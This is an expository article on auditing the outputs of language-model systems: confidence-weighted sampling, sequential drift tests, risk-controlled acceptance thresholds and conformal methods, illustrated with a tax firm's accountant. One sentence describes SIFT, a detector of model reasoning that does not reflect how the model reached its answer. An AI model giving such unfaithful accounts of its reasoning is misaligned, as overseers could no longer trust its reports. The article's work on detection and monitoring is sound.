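Small audits are easy to overrate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a reference dataset on clinical trials that researchers built with a language model's help. Experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35 of them. They also reviewed 24 random items from the rest and confirmed them all, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 12% in that group. The paper nevertheless concludes that the dataset is about as accurate as one labelled entirely by people.

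A low average error rate can also hide a group with many errors. *DelistBench* (2026) tested language models that search the web to complete a database of corporate events. Among the records that the system accepted without review, the error rate was between 2.5% and 6.8%, depending on the model. Among the accepted positive records, it was between 44% and 71%. The overall rate was low because nearly all the accepted records were negative, and the models were usually right about those.

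Suppose 225 of the tax firm's 360 undetected errors are in 900 answers about inheritance tax. Checking all 9,000 accepted answers would cost 9,000 and save only 7,200, but checking those 900 would cost 900 and save 4,500. An audit of 300 accepted answers would include about 30 on inheritance tax, of which seven or eight would be wrong. That would be enough to suggest checking the rest of the answers on that topic.

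The audit also provides labels for fitting a new calibration map, so the map doesn't have to extrapolate. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) found a similar need for recalibration in a commercial system that filters items before an auction. ECE was four to five times as high among the items that reached the auction as at the model's output. Adding a calibration map just before the auction cut ECE among those items by 60–71%.

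### Using confidence to choose the sample

A firm can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by using confidence in two ways: as a first guess at each label and as a guide to which answers to check. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed this approach for estimating averages and other statistics from partly labelled data. If s_i is the confidence score and y_i the correctness label, the estimated accuracy is

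(1/n) × Σ [s_i + (y_i − s_i) × ξ_i / π_i].

The first term is the average score. The second is the mean residual from the test of new generators, weighted to account for how the firm chose which outputs to check. Because the second term corrects the first term's error on average, the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated.

Zrnic and Candès prove that the best checking probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the model's error, √E[(y − s)² | x]. If the scores equal the true probabilities, this is √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.1 for a score of 0.99. An answer scored 0.99 is therefore checked about a fifth as often as one scored 0.5, whereas a rule proportional to 1 − s would check it a fiftieth as often. In practice the size of the error is unknown, so they estimate it and mix the resulting probabilities with a uniform rate.

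The table shows how many labels this saved in their experiments. The middle column compares it with random sampling without predictions, and the last column compares it with random sampling that uses them.

| Task | Labels saved, compared with a random sample alone | Labels saved, compared with a random sample plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging in a survey | over 85% | about 25% |
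| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in census data | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relation between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

The last column measures the benefit of choosing labels by confidence. Except in the census data, most of the saving came from using the predictions rather than from that choice.

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text labelled by GPT-4o. They prompted GPT-4o for its confidence in each label. As human labels came in, they trained a predictor to estimate the model's errors from that confidence, then used the predicted errors to set the sampling probabilities. The table shows results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels alone.

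| Quantity estimated | Gain, confidence-based sample | Gain, random sample | How often 90% intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between wording and stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

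On all five tasks, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than human labelling alone for the same precision. Better sampling doesn't account for all of its advantage over the random sample, because Gligorić and colleagues also adjusted the weight given to GPT-4o's labels, while the random-sample version always gave them full weight. The last column shows that using GPT-4o's labels without any human labels can reverse the direction of a relationship. This happened on the global warming task, where GPT-4o agreed with people most.

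#### What has followed

Later work has mostly dealt with unreliable confidence. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reused GPT-4o's labels and set the probability of checking each one in proportion to one minus the model's stated confidence. Overconfidence made some of these probabilities very small, and the resulting confidence intervals were often wide. The paper's remedy blends these probabilities with a uniform rate and chooses the blend by its estimated variance, allowing for errors in that estimate. The blend was essentially never worse than confidence-based or uniform sampling alone.

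*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) instead learns a flexible curve that maps uncertainty to sampling probability. On chest X-rays, its estimates were about as precise as those from a random sample with nearly three times as many labels. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to statistics that compare pairs or larger groups of data points.

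When even the cheap scores cost something, the firm also has to decide how many answers to score. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed share of scored answers to verify:

√[(cost of a score / cost of a check) × M / (V − M)],

where V is the variance of the true labels and M is the mean squared error of the scores. For a generator that is 80% accurate, V is 0.16. If M is 0.08 and a score costs a hundredth of a check, the firm should verify one scored answer in ten. If M is close to V or above it, the scores aren't worth buying for this purpose.

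Angelopoulos and colleagues found that varying the probability of a check by confidence was little better than checking the best fixed share of outputs on two of their three main tests. It helped clearly on the third, for which they had kept only the questions with the highest and lowest estimated uncertainty. According to Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) prove that sampling by uncertainty is asymptotically no better than sampling at a fixed rate for estimating an average with the help of predictions. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the predictions themselves save at most half of the labels when the model making them is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. A firm without good evidence about its confidence scores can therefore start with a plain random audit without losing much.

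### Catching errors and measuring them

Checking low-scoring answers finds the most errors, but estimating how many errors remain requires random checks on accepted answers. If the firm can't pay for extra checks, these random checks will replace some of the checks on low-scoring answers.

An audit of accepted answers has a low net cost if finding an error can still prevent the loss it would cause. If a check costs c = 1 and each error found saves L = 20, the expected net cost per check is 1 − 20e at an error rate e. For 300 checks, that comes to 240 if 1% of the accepted answers are wrong and 60 if 4% are. At 5%, the expected savings equal the cost of the audit.

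If the firm has exactly 1,000 checks, the 300 it uses to audit accepted answers must come from those planned for low-scoring answers. If 40% of the 300 low-scoring answers left unchecked are wrong, the accountant misses 120 errors and finds 12 others, a net loss of 108 errors, or 2,160. The firm could instead audit 30 accepted answers in each of ten batches, which gives the same 300 labels with a net loss of about 11 errors per batch. Combining batches works only if the error rate stays the same from one to the next, so the firm also has to watch for changes.

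### Detecting drift

Repeating an ordinary statistical test for change after every new label leads to false alarms. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. One common version repeats a test on the most recent labels. When Li ran it on data in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs.

A *sequential test* limits the false-alarm rate no matter how often the firm checks the results. One such test treats each audited answer as a bet against the claim that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong. The firm starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 4 after each wrong answer and by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, after each correct one. If exactly 1% are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake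 by 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the firm raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 140 checks on average.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses tests of this kind to raise an alarm only when performance worsens by more than a chosen tolerance. The method compares an upper limit on the old error rate with a lower limit on the new one, and updates the lower limit with each new label. It can also track the Brier score, but not log loss, because it needs a penalty with a maximum and log loss has none.

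Directly monitoring a model's errors avoids alarms about harmless changes in its inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Only shifting the digits to a different position consistently harmed the classifier, although those images arguably looked the least damaged to a person.

A single test becomes slow to react after a long quiet period. With 1% of answers wrong, the stake in the betting example typically shrinks to less than a thousandth of its starting value after 500 checks, and it has to recover before it can reach 20. To avoid this, the firm can start a new test at every check and raise an alarm when any of them reaches its limit, but the guarantee is then weaker. A limit of 20 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 checks apart on average, so a firm that wants an average of 1,000 needs a limit of 1,000.

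Users can combine confidence-based sampling with these tests. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give every item a minimum probability of being sampled and weight the labels, and their intervals remain valid whenever the user stops. On Chatbot Arena data, they needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a small number of true labels with a model's predictions and still control false alarms.

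Li combines several of these ideas in one monitor, which uses a strong language model as the verifier. Every output has a minimum chance of being checked, and that chance rises as evidence of a problem builds up. The monitor runs a separate test for each topic. This mattered when quality fell in only one topic, because a single test on all topics combined never detected the drop, even when it sampled 30% of the outputs. Increasing the checks as evidence grew took fewer checks than a fixed rate, but it was slower to raise an alarm and no better at detecting the faintest changes.

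An alarm can also mean that the verifier has changed. To check for this, Li keeps a fixed set of items with human labels and has the current verifier score them again at regular intervals. Changes in the generator can't affect these items, so any shift in their scores comes from the verifier. The method correctly identified the verifier as the cause in all 60 runs in which a newer model silently replaced it, and in 110 of 120 runs in which it received stricter instructions. A firm that employs an accountant can run a similar check by occasionally mixing answers with known verdicts into the ones the accountant reviews.

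## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Audits reveal a bad threshold only after some errors have got through. A firm can also choose its threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted answers is below a target from the start. The methods estimate the error rate from a random sample of verified answers and use the scores only to rank answers, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

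In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this idea to neural networks and called it *selection with guaranteed risk*. The user sets a target error rate and a small probability, δ, that the true error rate may exceed it. With a target of 2% and δ = 0.001, an image classifier could accept 59% of photographs from ImageNet. A prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses. On about 25,000 test photographs, 1.9% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

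### From a count of errors to an upper limit

Suppose an accountant has verified 500 random answers. Of these, 200 have a score of at least 0.95, and 4 of the 200 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but a true rate of 4% would produce four or fewer errors about one time in ten. The 95% upper limit is the error rate b at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(200, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(200 − j) = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to 4.

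The solution is about 4.5%. This exact binomial bound holds regardless of how well the scores of the 200 answers predict their accuracy. More labels bring the limit closer to the observed error rate. With 20 errors in 1,000 accepted answers, the limit would be about 2.9%.

A 5% chance of failure applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If the firm tries many thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most answers, it is more likely to pick one that met the target by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore test only a few. They sort the labelled outputs by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle. If its upper limit is below the target, they try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. This takes nine steps with 500 labels, and they allow each step a ninth of δ. With an overall δ of 0.05, the upper limit for 4 errors in 200 rises from 4.5% to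 6.1%.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tests thresholds in a fixed order to avoid splitting δ among them. Its judges are language models that predict which of two texts people prefer. The target is a minimum rate of agreement with people on the pairs that a judge decides.

1. People label a random sample of pairs, the calibration set.
2. The cheapest judge gives its preference and a confidence score for each pair. To get the score, the researchers prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the probabilities.
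3. Starting with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, they compute the exact upper limit on the rate of disagreement. They lower the threshold until the limit exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that passed.
4. Pairs below this threshold go to a stronger judge. Its threshold comes from the same procedure, applied to the calibration pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

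With three judges, each gets a third of δ, so the chance that any of them misses the target is at most δ.

The table applies the third step to the accountant's 500 answers, with a target error rate of 5%.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
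| 0.80 | 400 | 18 | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The firm stops at 0.90, where the limit is above 5%, and uses 0.95. If it relied on the observed error rates instead, it would use 0.80 and accept twice as many answers.

Every test can use the full δ because the firm tests the thresholds in order, from highest to lowest, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the highest such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Lower thresholds add no further risk, since the firm reaches them only after making that mistake. The firm has to fix the list before it looks at the labels, and the highest threshold must accept enough labeled answers. Even with no errors, the upper limit doesn't fall below 5% until there are 59 accepted answers, so a firm that started with a threshold accepting only 30 would stop immediately.

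Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. They used 500 calibration labels, set δ to 0.1 and targeted 90% agreement with people. The judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of pairs decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
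| All three judges, each deciding at 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with enough observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value missed the target agreement in most runs. Fitting a threshold to the observed agreement also missed it about half the time, because a threshold that only just meets the target on 500 labels is about as likely to fall short on new data as to meet it. *Trust or Escalate* decided a share of pairs only two percentage points lower than the fitted threshold did, and the two cheaper judges made more than half of its decisions.

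Better confidence scores let the method decide more pairs, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. Prompting GPT-4 with different annotators' choices lowered its expected calibration error on the summaries from 0.196 to 0.039. The pairs the method leaves undecided seem harder for people to judge. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on undecided pairs and 90% on decided ones.

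### What the guarantee assumes

The labels have to be right. If the accountant misses a quarter of the errors, the 4.5% limit applies only to errors the accountant would notice, and the limit on all errors is 6%.

The guarantee also weakens if the firm uses the same labels to choose between versions of its system. Suppose it rewrites the checker's prompt 20 times, tests each version on the same 500 answers and keeps the one that accepts the most answers. If each version has a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly pass. To keep the guarantee, the firm can divide δ by 20 for each test, or choose a version first and then test it on newly verified answers.

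*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how much dividing δ can reduce the share of outputs accepted. The study used only ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and one trained network, so it gives no evidence about shift. It compared five confidence scores, each with 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. To cover all 315 combinations with 95% confidence, each test used δ = 0.05/315. The table gives the share of test images that could be accepted under each of three scores with a target error rate of 5%. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, and distance measures how far an image's internal features are from the average for its predicted class.

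| Calibration labels | Entropy | Distance | Entropy, top probability and distance combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 71% | none | none |
| 500 | 81% | none | 68% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 62% | 81% |

"None" means no threshold passed, so the system would send every image for verification. Because δ is so small, the upper limit falls below 5% only with at least 171 accepted labels, even if all of them are correct. A set of 250 therefore allows few errors, and a score that ranks errors slightly worse may have no passing threshold.

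The limits were also well above the actual error rates. With 1,000 labels, the entropy threshold accepted 846 calibration images, 15 of them misclassified. The resulting limit was 4.0%, while the error rate on the test images was 2.1%. If only one threshold, chosen in advance, had been tested, the limit would have been about 2.7%. A firm that tests fewer combinations could therefore accept more outputs with the same labels.

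### When the accepted group changes

The guarantee also requires calibration answers and future answers to come from the same distribution. Suppose 90% of the tax answers scored above 0.95 are on familiar topics, where 1% are wrong, and 10% are on unfamiliar topics, where 11% are wrong. The overall error rate is 2%, so the accountant's limit of 4.5% holds. If new clients raise the unfamiliar share to 50%, the error rate rises to 6%, above the limit. In 10,000 accepted answers, that is 600 errors instead of 200. If each error costs the firm 20, the extra 400 cost it 8,000.

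More labels from the old clients would only give the firm a more precise estimate of the error rate for those clients. With 400 errors in 20,000 accepted answers, the upper limit on that rate would be about 2.2%, while the true rate for the new mix is still 6%.

The guarantee still holds in practice under some shifts. Jung and colleagues divided conversations from Chatbot Arena into two sets with no chatbots in common, calibrated the judges on one set and tested them on the other. The method met its target in at least 90.7% of runs at every target from 70% to 90%. With a target of 85%, it decided 55% of pairs, compared with 63% when the two sets shared chatbots. This is encouraging for a firm that changes its generator but not its questions. But average agreement in the shifted test was only 0.2 points above the 85% target. An exact limit based on a few hundred labels would normally leave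 a margin of several points, so a larger shift might have pushed agreement below the target.

The most dependable repair is to recalculate the limit from a random audit of currently accepted answers. If the true error rate is 2% and the target is 5%, auditing 200 answers gives about a 63% chance of confirming that the threshold is safe, and auditing 500 gives about a 97% chance. The other repairs need fewer new labels or none, but they rely instead on assumptions about the shift.

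### Conformal thresholds and weights

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered, can limit the share of errors that go unverified. Suppose the firm has 99 verified wrong answers, sets its threshold at the 90th lowest of their scores, and verifies every new answer that scores at or below it. If the next wrong answer comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the firm has at least a 90% chance of verifying it.

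Catching about 90% of errors doesn't bound the error rate among accepted answers. If a firm's generator makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 answers, the firm still accepts about 200 of them. Those errors are 5% of the accepted answers if the firm accepts 4,000, and 20% if it accepts 1,000.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted the method to a change in the mix of inputs by giving each calibration example an importance weight and setting the threshold from the weighted ranking. Suppose 66 of the 99 wrong answers are about payroll tax and 33 about inheritance tax, and the new mix gives them weights of 0.2 and 1.8. If 8 of the 9 errors above the old threshold are about inheritance, those nine errors have 14.6 of the total weight of 72.6, so the old threshold would miss about 20% of errors in the new mix instead of 9%. For a new inheritance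 answer, the weighted method raises the threshold until only about four of the 99 errors are above it.

The method also counts the new answer's own weight, as if it belonged to an error with an infinitely high score. If that weight is more than a tenth of the total, no threshold gives 90% protection, and the firm has to verify the answer. Provided the weights are right, the method therefore sends very unfamiliar inputs to the accountant.

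Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, aiming for prediction intervals that contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Without a shift in the inputs, the intervals did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers changed the mix of inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. Results varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because it reduced the effective sample size.

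This is a favourable case, because each measurement had only five input variables and the two sets overlapped. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that covariate shift must hold and that the weights must be known or well approximated. Both requirements are hard to meet for text, as Afrin and Shihab found with their language tasks.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes Podkopaev and Ramdas's weighted version of conformal prediction for label shift, and results on how much a shift of limited size can harm the unweighted method. The same reasoning gives a rough safety margin for selective verification. If at most 3% of accepted answers are of a new kind and the rest have an error rate of at most 4.5%, the overall error rate can't exceed 0.97 × 4.5% + 3%, or about 7.4%, even if every answer of the new kind is wrong. The firm needs other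 evidence for the 3%.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to verify an output when its confidence score seems unreliable. Fisch and colleagues train a second network to decide which inputs to accept. Because they don't know how new inputs will differ from the training data, they create many altered versions of that data and train the network mainly on those where confidence is least reliable. They hope the network will also detect other kinds of change. It often did in their experiments, but they state that this is not guaranteed.

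Their method also aims for reliable probabilities rather than rare errors. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, predicting "no cancer" will be wrong three times in ten, so an ordinary selective classifier might withhold a prediction. Their method can still report the 30% if it is reliable, because a doctor can use that figure.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) try to reject ordinary mistakes, mistakes on altered inputs, and mistakes on inputs that belong to none of the classes the model knows, all at once. They propose scores based on the gaps between the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities, and report that these separate right from wrong predictions more reliably than existing scores. They do not address how to build the calibration set needed to choose a threshold. Better scores let a firm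 accept more outputs at a given error rate, but the firm still needs relevant labels to know that rate.

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, builds familiarity into the score, which he abbreviates to SDM. It combines three quantities:

- *Similarity*, q, counts how many of the nearest training examples in a row the model classified correctly and in the same class as the new input.
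- *Distance*, d, is close to 1 if the nearest training example is very close, and 0 if it is farther away than any distance in the calibration data.
- *Magnitude*, z, is the network's raw output for each class.

With two classes, such as "correct" and "incorrect", the probability of the first is

(2 + q)^(d × z₁) / [(2 + q)^(d × z₁) + (2 + q)^(d × z₂)].

Suppose z₁ is 2 higher than z₂. If q = 8 and d = 1, the probability is 0.99. Lowering q to 0 reduces it to 0.80, while lowering d to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.61. If d = 0, the probability is 0.5, however large the gap between the raw outputs. Later steps lower the estimate when there are few comparable calibration examples, and reject inputs that are too unlike the training data.

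Schmaltz reports that the resulting estimates are robust to distribution shifts, but his argument that accepted predictions are accurate assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The score also can't detect every change. For example, if a legislature changes an allowance, a question about it looks as familiar as before, so the now outdated answer still gets a high score.

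This kind of caution can leave many cases undecided. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) built a detector to flag written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. The detector had to abstain on 51% of cases to keep its error guarantee, which holds only as the number of labels becomes very large. Repeating a simpler detector with different random seeds and combining the results worked about as well when both methods abstained equally often.

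### Averages, groups and single answers

Conformal methods usually control the average error rate over all the calibration sets a firm might have drawn, so a firm with an unlucky set can miss the target. Jung and colleagues instead bound the chance that a particular firm's threshold misses the target. Both guarantees still cover only the average across different kinds of answer.

In the example with familiar and unfamiliar topics, the accepted answers met the 5% target under the old mix, but 11% of the unfamiliar ones were wrong. At a loss of 20 per error and a cost of 1 per check, the cost rule would have had every unfamiliar answer checked. Suppose the accountant's 200 accepted answers consisted of 180 familiar ones with 1 error and 20 unfamiliar ones with 3 errors. The upper limit on the error rate for the unfamiliar group would be about 34%, far too high to accept those answers unchecked.

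A firm that wants a guarantee for each group has to calculate a separate limit for each. To certify an error rate of at most 5% in ten groups at once with 95% confidence, it needs at least 104 accepted labels per group, or 1,040 in total, even if none is wrong. A single overall limit would need at least 59.

Schmaltz requires accuracy within each predicted class and each true class. For a checker that judges answers correct or incorrect, this is much stricter than requiring overall accuracy. If 950 of 1,000 accepted answers are right, a checker that calls all of them correct is 95% accurate overall, but it fails his requirement because it is wrong about all 50 errors.

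No useful method can guarantee a low error rate for every possible input without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any interval method that reaches its target coverage for almost every individual input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average wherever inputs never repeat exactly. The equivalent in selective verification is to check every output. A firm that has never seen a question before can use evidence from similar questions, but it then has to assume that the similarity it measures is relevant to correctness.
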